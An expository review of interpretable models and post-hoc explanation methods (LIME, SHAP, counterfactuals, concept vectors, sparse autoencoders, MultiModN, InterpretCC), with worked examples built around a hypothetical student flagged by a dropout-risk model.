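*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why Rashomon ratios are often large in fields such as criminal justice, health care and education. It attributes them to noise, meaning that cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Of 100 students with records exactly like Leah's, perhaps 65 will not graduate on time. An illness, a parent's new job or a good tutor may determine which ones, and none of these is in the records. A model that uses only the records can be right about at most 65 of the 100 on average, however complex it is.

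Semenova and colleagues' argument has four steps. First, noise makes a model's error vary more from one sample of students to another. Second, a complex model can then fit chance patterns in the training data, so it does worse on students it has not seen. Third, an analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, for example from deep trees to shallow ones. Fourth, a larger share of the models in the simpler class perform nearly as well as the best one. Semenova and colleagues proved the fourth step for decision trees under certain assumptions and observed it in 19 datasets.

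Noise therefore raises the ratio partly because of how analysts respond to it. The amount of data also matters. The gap between training and test results tends to shrink as the number of records grows, so a state with a million student records has less reason to simplify its models than a district with two thousand.

### The FICO credit challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, ran a competition on a dataset of people's credit histories. Entrants had to build a black-box model that predicted who would default on a loan and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead and won the FICO Recognition Prize. The model combines related inputs, such as those on late payments, into small scores and then combines those scores into one.

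*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared a later version of this two-layer model with other methods, using 23 inputs.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.697 | 0.757 |
| Boosted trees | 0.723 | 0.789 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Support vector machine, nonlinear | 0.727 | 0.799 |
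| Eight-layer neural network | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 0.731 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 | 0.806 |

The figures varied by roughly 0.02 to 0.03 across ten test samples, so apart from the random forest's low score, the differences are too small to mean much. Even simpler models performed about as well. An additive model with 11 inputs and no interactions had an accuracy of 0.723 and an AUC of 0.790, and a tree with seven end points was right about 72% of the time.

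For this dataset, the organisers were wrong to assume that an accurate model had to be a black box. But the evidence is limited, because Rudin and colleagues ran all the models themselves, including the black boxes they argue against, and one dataset cannot establish what usually happens. Every model was also wrong about more than a quarter of the applicants, so a readable model would still have produced many mistaken refusals.

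In 2001, Breiman wrote that accurate models generally need to be complex. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts a reply from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair, Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley said that all the company's models with between 27 and 36 inputs performed equally well, and that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman regarded this as an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm. Rudin also thinks Breiman saw a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy because the only simple models he considered were linear models and CART trees. Comparisons across many datasets would settle this better than credit scoring alone.

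Rudin has proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. A school district could adopt the weaker rule without legislation by writing it into its purchasing contracts.

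### Video, speech and text

The argument for simple models is weaker when outcomes are not noisy or when individual inputs mean little on their own. Rudin points out that whether a photograph contains a chair is not a matter of chance, and that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. A model that used only a few pixels would be easy to interpret but almost useless, because one pixel carries hardly any information about what is in the picture.

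The argument for simple models applies well to predicting dropout from school records. It applies poorly to transcribing a student's speech, because the recording usually contains the right answer and finding it takes a complex model. Estimating engagement from video falls in between, because the inputs are raw pixels but the label is someone's uncertain judgement. Even a short rule about how long a student looks at the screen would need a neural network to measure the time. If the network misread faces in poor light, Leah could check the rule's arithmetic correctly and still miss the error.

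For images, Rudin favours neural networks with some interpretability built in. Rudin and colleagues also accept that interpretability is probably unnecessary when the stakes are low or when people can check and correct the output. For example, software that transcribes a student's speech might not need to be interpretable if the student can compare the transcript with the recording before anyone grades it.

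### Whether simplicity creates inequity

Advocates of simple models often say that these models make unfairness easier to find. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) argues that simplifying a model can itself cause unfairness. In the paper's example, a college simplifies admissions by no longer reading essays, so disadvantaged students who write excellent ones lose a way to show their ability.

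Suppose 200 people, half of them from a disadvantaged group, apply for 90 places. In either group, students with strong essays would earn an average first-year mark of 90, and the rest would average 50. Sixty of the advantaged applicants have strong essays, compared with 30 of the disadvantaged ones, whose schools had fewer resources. Apart from their essays, the applicants all look alike.

| How the college fills the 90 places | Average mark | Disadvantaged students admitted |
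|---|---|---|
| Lottery, ignoring essays | 68 | 45 |
| Advantaged group first, ignoring essays | 74 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged students with strong essays first, then a lottery | 73 | 55 |
| Strong essays first, whatever the group | 90 | 30 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a simple rule as one that puts different applicants in the same category and gives them all the category's average score. They prove that a more complex rule can always do at least as well on both quality and equity, however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places. In the table, the third rule beats the lottery in this way. They also prove that simplifying creates a reason to discriminate. When the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group as well doesn't improve its predictions of future marks. Once it ignores the essays, it can raise the average mark from 68 to 74 by favouring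 the advantaged group.

Rudin and colleagues reply that the result concerns simplifying a function that is already known. A district that learns from noisy outcomes doesn't start with a known function, and a simple model may predict just as well as a complex one. This reply is stronger on accuracy than on equity, because two models can be equally accurate overall even if one of them groups a small number of strong disadvantaged students with weaker students.

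The theorems are not a strong argument for black boxes either. They compare a simple rule with the truth, not with a trained network, and a network that is not given the essays has the same problem as a short formula that omits them. The full-information rule is also not automatically fairer. Reading everyone's essay gives the highest marks in the table but admits fewer disadvantaged students than the lottery. The rule that improves on the lottery in both marks and the number of disadvantaged students admitted uses group membership, which the law may forbid. The theorems also require the disadvantaged group's representation to fall at every step up in quality. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower group average is not enough.

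A district can look for missing inputs by checking whether students from different groups with the same score graduate at the same rate. If they don't, the model may lack an input that would distinguish these students. A short formula at least lets people see what it leaves out. Rudin suspects that many judges who use COMPAS scores don't know that the model ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

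### Choosing among equally good models

Models with the same accuracy can rely on different inputs. Rudin and colleagues tested this on the FICO data by scrambling one input at a time and measuring how much each model's error rose. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the error of logistic regression by 23% but had no effect on the two-layer additive model. That model relied most on the number of recent credit inquiries, while boosted trees relied most on an outside estimate of risk. One model could therefore classify an applicant as a bad risk while another classified the same person as acceptable, and a lender would have no reason based on overall accuracy to prefer either model.

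Many simple models can perform almost equally well on the same data. For a dataset of COMPAS cases, an algorithm called TreeFARMS found 1,365 small decision trees with close to the best performance. Rudin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because people can search these trees for one that treats groups more equally or agrees better with expert knowledge, with little or no loss of accuracy.

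It also gives the district more to justify. If an equally accurate model would have left Leah in her mathematics class, the district cannot tell the appeal panel that the data alone put her over the cut-off. It has to explain why it chose this model. It might say, for example, that the alternative counted suspensions and so penalised students at stricter schools. The panel would have more reason to believe that explanation if the district had written it down before learning which students each model would flag.

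## The case for complex models with explanations added afterwards

Simple models struggle most with video, speech and free text. A school that wants to use such data could keep a large network and add a post-hoc explanation. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify most explanation methods as post-hoc. Post-hoc methods do not change the model's parameters, so the school loses no accuracy by adding an explanation.

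### What people need to know

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation should help people understand why they got a result, give them grounds to contest it, and show what would have to change for a better result next time. None of this requires them to follow the model's calculation. With such an explanation, Leah could learn that absences raised her score, find the 12 that belong to another student, and know what would get her back into the mathematics class.

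Wachter and colleagues also doubt that anyone could convey the full calculation. They cite a classic finding that people can hold about seven items in working memory, while a modern network can have more than ten million parameters. If the law required institutions to explain a model's internal logic to laypeople, it could rule out many standard methods.

Engineers also need explanations, because a model can be highly accurate in testing and still have a serious fault. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a model to tell whether messages came from an online discussion group about atheism or one about Christianity. It classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly, but explanations of individual predictions showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training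 messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. An essay-grading model could make the same kind of mistake if it learned to reward a heading that one teacher's strong class always used.

This example supports using explanations to help engineers find faults, a more modest use than justifying a decision to an appeal panel. But the method Ribeiro and colleagues used works on any model that accepts an input and returns a score, so a district could use it to compare a decision tree, a neural network and a vendor's product whose code it has never seen.

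### LIME

That method is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a simple linear model to the black box's behaviour around a single case. LIME first describes the case in pieces that people recognise, such as the words in a message or the patches of an image. It then makes many copies of the case, removing pieces at random, and runs the black box on each copy. It fits the linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's weights, usually limited to a few pieces, are the explanation.

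Suppose Leah's district switches to a network that nobody can interpret, and it again gives her a score of 0.70. Her file has two unusual values, 20 absences (8 is typical) and a grade average of 1.9 (2.7 is typical). Staff can replace either value with the typical one and run the network again.

| Absences | Grades | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.20 |
| Leah's | Typical | 0.35 |
| Typical | Leah's | 0.40 |
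| Leah's | Leah's | 0.70 |

Absences alone add 0.15 and poor grades alone add 0.20, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.15 is an interaction.

A small version of LIME could use just these four records. It might give Leah's real record full weight, the records with one change half weight, and the record with two changes quarter weight. The best linear formula would then start at 0.133 and add 0.25 for absences and 0.30 for grades, for a total of 0.683. This is slightly below the true score because a formula with no interaction between absences and grades cannot match all four records. If all four records count equally, the formula adds 0.225 for absences and 0.275 for grades, and the total is 0.663. Leah's explanation therefore depends partly on how heavily the designer weights records close to hers.

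Real uses of LIME involve far more copies. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by an image network took about ten minutes. They also describe two ways the method can fail. First, the chosen pieces may not capture what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels brown-tinted photographs "retro", removing patches will not reveal this, because the tint is everywhere. Second, the model's output may change so sharply around the case that no linear formula fits. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the formula matches the black box, which would at least warn Leah's parents about a poor fit.

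### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's designers had chosen its weights by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the members and the difference between a student's score and a baseline score as the winnings.

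To calculate the shares, the software adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes. Leah's baseline is 0.20. If absences come first, they add 0.15 and grades then add 0.35. If grades come first, they add 0.20 and absences then add 0.30. The averages are:

absences: (0.15 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.225

grades: (0.35 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.275

The baseline and the two shares add up to exactly 0.70. Lundberg and Lee list this as one of three properties that a good attribution should have. The second is that an input missing from the case gets a share of zero. The third is that an input's share does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are. They show that among methods that add up a share for each input, only Shapley values have all three.

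The shares are easy to misread because each contains half of the 0.15 interaction. With typical attendance, Leah's score would fall to 0.40, as the table shows, because the whole interaction disappears without the absences. Her parents might instead subtract only the 0.225 share and expect a score of 0.475. Splitting the interaction equally is a sensible way to divide a total, but it does not predict what happens when one input changes.

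Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Forty inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of combinations and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but it weights the combinations so that the formula leads to the Shapley values. For Leah, this weighting makes the formula give exactly 0.20 and 0.70 for the first and last rows of the table, and it counts the two middle rows equally. The result is again 0.225 and 0.275.

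Most models cannot run with an input missing, so analysts have to replace it with something. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says the choice of replacement is often the most consequential one in the method. Suppose a model gives students a score of 0.60 if they have many absences and 0.20 if they don't, and ignores suspensions. Half of all students have many absences, compared with three quarters of suspended students. A suspended student with many absences scores 0.60, against an average of 0.40 for all students.

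If analysts fill gaps with values drawn from all students, absences get the whole difference of 0.20 and the suspension gets nothing. If they instead draw from students who match on the known inputs, knowing about the suspension raises the expected score from 0.40 to 0.50 before anyone looks at absences. The final shares are then 0.15 for absences and 0.05 for the suspension, even though the model never used it.

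Researchers who favour filling gaps independently say that the alternative confuses correlation with causation. Their opponents reply that independent filling tests the model on records that no real student would have. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the different versions give such different results that the proof of uniqueness loses its meaning. An appeal panel that wants to know whether the model uses suspensions should ask for the version with independent filling, which correctly gives an unused input a value of zero. A district's report of "SHAP values" is incomplete unless it names the rule used to fill gaps.

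### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different result, without dividing the score among the inputs. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the income and running the model again. The explanation is also exact, unlike a LIME formula, which only approximates the score.

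To find a counterfactual, the software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered record that minimises

λ × (score of the altered record − target score)² + distance from the real record

The method raises λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the altered record scores close enough. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each input by how much that input usually varies (the median distance of people's values from the median), then adding up the results. This distance measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read.

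They tested the search on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The target was an average predicted grade. When they used plain squared differences as the distance and restricted race to the two codes in the data, the search found that one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4, although US averages normally stop at about 4. With the adjusted distance, the search left that student's grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

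The search also changed the race of both Black students in the published examples to white. To get an average prediction, one of them would have needed to be white and to have an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28. These changes are direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race had no effect, because a counterfactual describes only some of the inputs that matter. For example, the search never changed the race of the white students, even though their predictions came from the same network.

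Leah's case has two simple counterfactuals. With typical attendance, her score would have been 0.40, and with typical grades it would have been 0.35. Either change alone would have put her below the cut-off of 0.50, so both counterfactuals are true and someone has to decide which to report.

The distance formula may determine that decision without anyone noticing. If absences usually vary by 4 days, removing 12 of them is a change of 3 units. If grade averages usually vary by 0.4, raising Leah's by 0.8 is a change of 2 units. The search would report the grade change because it is smaller. Her parents would receive a true explanation that gives them no reason to check the attendance record, where the mistake is.

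Wachter and colleagues accept that a single counterfactual can be too narrow, and recommend giving people several different ones. The DiCE method does this by adding a term to the search that rewards variety. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, applied DiCE, LIME and two versions of SHAP to networks that predicted whether students would pass one of five online courses. The networks used 42 measures of behaviour per week, so a ten-week course would give 420 inputs. One measure was the ratio of weekend to weekday clicks, and a counterfactual about that ratio could be true but useless as advice.

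Wachter and colleagues' search treats the inputs as if each could change without affecting the others. They consider this reasonable for finding mistakes in a record, since a clerk can enter the wrong number of absences without changing anything else. It is less reasonable for giving advice, because if Leah attended more often, her grades might rise too, and the district might have retrained the model by the time it scored her again.

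Images pose a further problem for counterfactuals, because a search can often change a network's output by altering many pixels too slightly for anyone to see. The altered picture is close to the original but unlike anything a camera would record, and it gives a person nothing to act on. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals for images needed more research before anyone could rely on them.

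### Models that use several kinds of data

When a model combines several kinds of data, its raw inputs are often too small or too abstract to explain separately. *Cross-modal Affinity-aligned Multimodal Learning Analytics for Predicting Student Collaboration Satisfaction* (Tsai, Lee and Tung, 2026) used SHAP to analyse a model that estimated how satisfied 50 middle-school students were with group work in a computer game. The model combined facial movements, head position, gaze and game logs, and a language model turned each logged event into 768 numbers. SHAP can assign each of those numbers a share of the prediction, but a teacher could not interpret it.

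One solution is to add up the shares for each kind of data. *Deep Multimodal Wearable Sensor Fusion for Detection of Body-Focused Repetitive Behaviors* (2026) does this for a model that detects habits such as hair-pulling from wearable sensors. Because the sensors supply different amounts of data, the paper reports both the total for each kind and the average per input. These two measures can rank the sensors differently. If a camera supplies 300 inputs with shares of 0.001 each and a wristband supplies 5 with shares of 0.02 each, the camera has the larger total (0.30 against 0.10), but each wristband input has 20 times the share of a camera input.

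These totals usually ignore plus and minus signs. If one part of Leah's face raises an engagement estimate by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, her face gets a total of 0.4 even though its net effect is zero. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) criticizes MM-SHAP, a widely cited method for images and text, for ignoring signs and for hiding interactions between the two modalities.

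Analysts can also treat each kind of data as a single input. With text, audio and video there are only eight combinations, so exact Shapley values take little computation. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a model that classified the sentiment of speakers in online videos as negative, neutral or positive. Text had the largest share in 681 of 728 predictions. A school that bought such a system to analyse faces and voices would learn that its predictions depend mostly on the transcript.

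Kong and colleagues caution that this shows what the model depends on, not that faces and voices contain no useful information. They say nobody should use the explanations as evidence about an individual. However, the shares might help a school choose which cases to review, because the model was wrong 38.9% of the time when text and video pushed the prediction in opposite directions, compared with 32.4% otherwise.

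Other methods report the interaction separately. *Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives one figure for the image, one for the text and one for their joint effect. Applied to Leah's absences and grades, its formula would give 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15, which matches the table more closely than two Shapley shares do. *Interpreting Multimodal Communication at Scale in Short-Form Video* (2026) also separates main effects from interactions, in a model of how much attention TikTok videos about mental health receive. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates an interaction for every pair of a word and an image patch. For 20 words and 49 patches, it produces 980 figures per prediction, which are more useful to a researcher than to a parent.

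Hasić and colleagues combine their three figures with counterfactuals. They use generative models to propose edits to the image and the text, which helps avoid the invisible pixel changes that made earlier image counterfactuals hard to use. In their main illustration, a model diagnoses a collapsed lung even though the accompanying report rules it out. The image accounts for 86.8% of the attribution, an unusually lopsided split for that model, so the software flags the case for review. Editing a medical tube out of the X-ray changes the diagnosis. The doctor can then check whether the model has learned to associate the tube with the disease.

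### Concept activation vectors

Another approach tests whether a network responds to a concept that people can name. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Glandorf, Fawzi and Käser, 2026) uses concept activation vectors to do this for a model of how students watch lecture videos.

The study used records of 77.3 million plays, pauses, jumps and speed changes from 66 courses at a technical university. For each moment of each video, it measured how many of the remaining viewers watched it, paused there, rewound to it or skipped ahead from it. The model had to identify the top 5% of moments for each behaviour using the surrounding 20 seconds of video. Large pretrained models converted the frames, slide text and transcript into embeddings (lists of numbers), and a small network used these to make the predictions. On courses left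 out of training, the AUC was 0.76 for rewinding, 0.74 for pausing, 0.69 for watching and 0.66 for skipping.

To explain the predictions, the researchers took 15 concepts from research on instructional design, such as a formula on the screen, a visible lecturer or a change of slide. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled 6,000 moments for all 15. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with human labels on nine concepts, but only at chance level on whether the speaker was starting a new point.

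The method then has four steps, shown here for formulas:

1. Run the labelled moments through the network and record the activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell moments with a formula from those without one. Its weights define a direction, the concept activation vector, that points towards "formula" in that layer.
3. For each moment that the network predicts as a peak, calculate how much its output would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction. Do the same for a direction trained on a random concept.
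4. Report the share of these moments in which the formula direction has the larger effect.

Suppose, for example, that a layer has two numbers, and raising them slightly changes the output at rates of 0.5 and −0.25. If the formula direction is (0.6, 0.8), moving along it changes the output at a rate of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. If a random direction gives a lower rate, such as −0.55, this moment counts towards the formula's score. A final score near 1 means that the concept nearly always pushes the prediction up more than a random direction does, and a score near 0 means that it nearly always pushes it up less.

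In the video study, slide changes and cuts scored close to 1 for pausing across all embeddings. Formulas made the model more likely to predict a pause when spoken, but less likely when they appeared in the slide text. Many scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. The score measures how often a concept has the larger effect, not how large that effect is, so these extreme scores do not show that the concepts were decisive.

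Glandorf and colleagues also trained a model on the 15 labels alone. With 500 training moments, the labels predicted pauses better than the embeddings did (AUC 0.66 against 0.62). But the labels levelled off at about 0.68, while the embeddings reached 0.72 with 5,000 moments and 0.77 with 19,000. This supports the claim that some useful signals need a complex model. It also means the explanation is incomplete, because the embeddings must contain something useful that the 15 labels leave out.

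The model predicts how groups of viewers behave, so a lecturer could use it to find a confusing passage before publishing a video. It was not built to explain why an individual student paused.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

Concept activation vectors are one of several methods that examine a network's internal numbers. An older one, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the neurons in the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed. It then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. If two neurons contributed in a ratio of 3 to 1 to an output of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) extended the method to a multimodal network that predicts when machine bearings will wear out.

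A probe is a small classifier trained to recover information from a network's activations, like the one in the second step above. Glandorf and colleagues recovered each of their yes-or-no concepts from at least one set of embeddings with an AUC of about 0.82. Even embeddings made from the transcript contained information about what was on the screen. So researchers have applied both probes and concept activation vectors to a model of human behaviour.

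A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but not that the network uses it. Engineers might recover students' gender from the activations of an engagement detector even if its output never depends on gender. The school would then have a reason to investigate, for example by comparing error rates for boys and girls, but it would not yet have evidence of discrimination.

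Probes can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders look for concepts without labels. They address the problem that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of them, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of "features", using only a few at a time. Its training minimises

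error in the rebuilt activations + λ × total strength of the features used

For a layer of 4,000 numbers, the dictionary might have 50,000 features, of which 50 are active for a given input. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "spelling mistakes". They can then strengthen or weaken the feature inside the original network and see how the output changes. The name is still an interpretation, since a feature called "spelling mistakes" might respond to the writing of students who are new to English.

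Circuit tracing follows such features through the network for one output. Researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute made of sparse features, calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, and remove the weak links. The result is a diagram of the main steps. For an essay grader, it might show a "spelling mistakes" feature activating a "weak writer" feature, which then lowers the mark for argument. Researchers would check this by suppressing the spelling feature in the original network and seeing whether the mark rises. Because the substitute does not copy the network perfectly, the diagram leaves out part of the calculation.

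Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing largely to study language models. Centaur and OmniSapiens are adapted from such models, so the same methods could in principle show what these models respond to when they predict people's choices or emotions. However, a school would often lack the access it needs, because all the methods in this group require a model's internal activations, which a vendor may refuse to share. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual searches need only the model's inputs and outputs.

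### Explanations written by language models

Language models can also explain an output in ordinary sentences. The simplest way is to have the model justify its own answer. For example, a model that grades essays might give a mark of 14 out of 20 and add that the argument lacks evidence. This reason can influence the mark only if the model writes it first, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it continues. Either way, the reason is more generated text, not a record of the model's calculation, so only testing can show whether it matches that calculation.

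A second approach uses a language model to turn the numerical output of another explanation method, such as SHAP, into prose. *Transparent Adaptive Learning via Data-Centric Multimodal Explainable AI* (Mosleh, Devlin and Solaiman, 2025) proposes this for learning software, with short encouraging messages for students, detailed dashboards for teachers and summaries for administrators. The approach is attractive because few school students would know how to interpret Shapley values.

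But the translation can add details that are not in the numbers. In one of Mosleh and colleagues' examples, the table has a SHAP value of −0.3 for algebraic expressions, and the message to the student says that the software is offering more practice because the student spent extra time on the last two problems. The SHAP value contains no information about time, so the language model would have to get that detail from another record or make it up, and the student could not tell which. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes earlier work in intensive care in which clinicians preferred narratives of this kind, even though some of their statements were unsupported.

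A school can reduce this risk by showing the original table beside the text. Leah's table would list 20 recorded absences as contributing 0.225 to her score. A friendly message might turn this into "missing school has put your graduation at risk", which presents a share of a score as a cause and omits the number 20, the one detail that would have let her parents find the mistake.

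## The case for neural networks designed to be interpretable

A third group of researchers would redesign neural networks so that people can read part of the calculation directly, whereas post-hoc methods describe an unchanged network from outside. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations, partly because different methods often explain the same prediction differently. But they expect developers to keep choosing large neural networks for their capabilities and ease of use, so they would rather change those networks than return to traditional models such as decision trees.

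That is both an argument about explanation and a forecast about what developers will do. It matters most for clickstreams, text and video, where simple models perform poorly.

### Five needs

Swamy, Frej and Käser list five things that people need from an explanation when they use a model's predictions to make decisions:

- *Real-time*: it arrives within seconds, while the decision is still open.
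- *Accurate*: it reflects how the network reached its output, or comes with a measure of confidence.
- *Actionable*: it helps people decide what to do next.
- *Human-interpretable*: people without a background in computer science can understand it.
- *Consistent*: similar cases get similar explanations, and a student's explanation does not change drastically from one prediction to the next.

Post-hoc methods can be too slow to be practical. In the doctoral thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) reports that explaining a prediction about one student often took ten minutes. At that rate, a course with 1,000 students would take one computer about a week.

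An explanation is "accurate" here if it correctly describes how the network made its prediction. It could meet all five needs even if the prediction about the student was wrong or the label behind it was invalid.

### MultiModN: one kind of data at a time

Most multimodal networks merge all their data at once, which makes it hard to separate the effect of each kind. Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues (2023), in *MultiModN*, built a network that takes in the kinds of data one after another. It keeps a "state", a list of numbers that works much like the running summary in a recurrent network:

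new state = encoder(old state, next kind of data)

prediction = decoder(current state)

The initial state contains nothing about the student, so a prediction from it mostly reflects how common the outcome is. The first encoder combines this state with, say, the student's quiz activity. The second encoder updates the result with video activity, and so on. The decoder, a small network, can turn the state into a prediction after every step. Training counts the errors at each step, so the network learns to make the early predictions itself, and no other method has to estimate them afterwards. Several decoders can use the same state, for example one for passing the course and one for dropping out.

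Swamy and colleagues tested the design on 5,611 students in a ten-week online course, with one encoder for work on problems and one for video use. In the steps they published for one student's first week, the problem data raised the predicted chance of passing, the video data lowered it, and the network correctly predicted a pass. A network that merged the two kinds of data at once was wrong about this student and produced no separate steps. An instructor could use the steps to start a conversation about how the student watches the lectures. However, one published example is not enough to tell how often the steps are informative.

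The size of each step can depend on the order of the data. If Leah's absences and grades were two kinds of data, her grades would seem to add 0.35 to her score when they came second, but only 0.20 when they came first. Shapley values average over the two orders, while MultiModN shows only one. A district that gave Leah's parents these steps should therefore also tell them the order and who chose it.

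Swamy and colleagues fixed the order during training for simplicity. They say that training on random orders could make the network insensitive to order, as earlier work with a similar design found. They also tested the network with different orders and combinations of hospital data, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a network that merged everything at once. But even if accuracy across many patients is similar, changing the order could still change the steps for one patient, or even the final prediction.

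The sequential design lost little or no accuracy compared with the merging network on ten tasks in medicine, education and weather forecasting. On the education data it had 12,159 parameters, compared with 427,421 for an equivalent transformer, a common type of large network. It therefore needs much less computing, but 12,159 parameters are still too many for a person to follow by hand.

### Data that are missing for a reason

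The sequence also helps when some data are missing. Suppose counsellors write notes only about students who are already in trouble. A network that requires notes for everyone has to fill the gaps with a placeholder, and it can learn that the placeholder means low risk. If the district then uses the network in a school with no counsellor, the network will underestimate every student's risk. MultiModN skips the notes encoder when there are no notes, so there is no placeholder to learn from.

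To test this, Swamy and colleagues removed one kind of data from up to 80% of the hospital patients in one diagnostic group, trained both networks, and then tested them with the data missing from the other group instead. When 80% of patients were affected, the AUC of the merging network fell to 0.385, which is worse than guessing, while MultiModN's fell by only about 10%. When the test data were complete, the two did not differ significantly.

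MultiModN is resistant to this problem but not immune. If an encoder runs mostly on healthy patients during training, it may learn to lower the predicted risk whenever it runs, whatever the data contain. The researchers also did not repeat the test on the education data, where a gap is useful information because it means the student did nothing that week. Schools have both gaps that the network should skip and gaps that it should count as zero, so someone has to decide which are which.

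### InterpretCC: limiting what the network uses

MultiModN separates the kinds of data but uses all the inputs of each kind. *InterpretCC* (Swamy, Montariol and colleagues, 2024) limits the inputs the network uses for each student in two ways.

In the first design, feature gating, a selector network takes in all the inputs and scores each one. Inputs that score above a threshold go to a second network, which makes the prediction, and the rest are blanked out. The number selected can vary, so an easy case might need two inputs and a hard one ten. The selector kept about 10% of the 45 inputs for the online courses, or four to five per student, and about 40% of the inputs in a breast cancer dataset.

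In the second design, group routing, people first sort the inputs into groups with meaningful names, such as effort or regularity. Each group has its own network, called an expert, which uses only that group's inputs. The selector gives each group a weight, often zero, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × expert₁(group 1) + weight₂ × expert₂(group 2) + …

If Leah's attendance expert gives 0.80 with a weight of 0.75, and her grades expert gives 0.40 with a weight of 0.25, her score is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Her parents could see that most of the score came from attendance.

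Swamy and colleagues compared both designs with an ordinary network on eight datasets. The figures for the four online courses are based on the first 40% of each course. They show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy for students who passed and the accuracy for those who failed. The figures for the other datasets show plain accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
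|---|---|---|---|
| Course: digital signal processing | 82.8% | 90.8% | 84.9% |
| Course: geometry | 73.0% | 71.9% | 81.6% |
| Course: household water treatment | 73.9% | 82.9% | 78.3% |
| Course: African cities | 74.9% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Breast cancer | 89.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| News topics | 89.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 91.1% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| Artificial data | 86.7% | 89.5% | 89.5% |

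Feature gating did significantly better than the ordinary network on two courses (digital signal processing and water treatment) and the artificial data, and significantly worse on breast cancer. Group routing did significantly better on geometry and breast cancer. The remaining differences were not significant.

The results support the claim that these designs need not reduce accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that the designs improve it. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the group-routing figures for the courses come from the best of three groupings. In geometry, grouping the inputs by the research papers that introduced them gave 69.6%, while grouping them by learning pattern gave 81.6%. Across the four courses, each grouping averaged within about 1.5 points of the ordinary network. The table also has no sparse trees or scoring systems, so it cannot show whether the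 courses needed a network at all.

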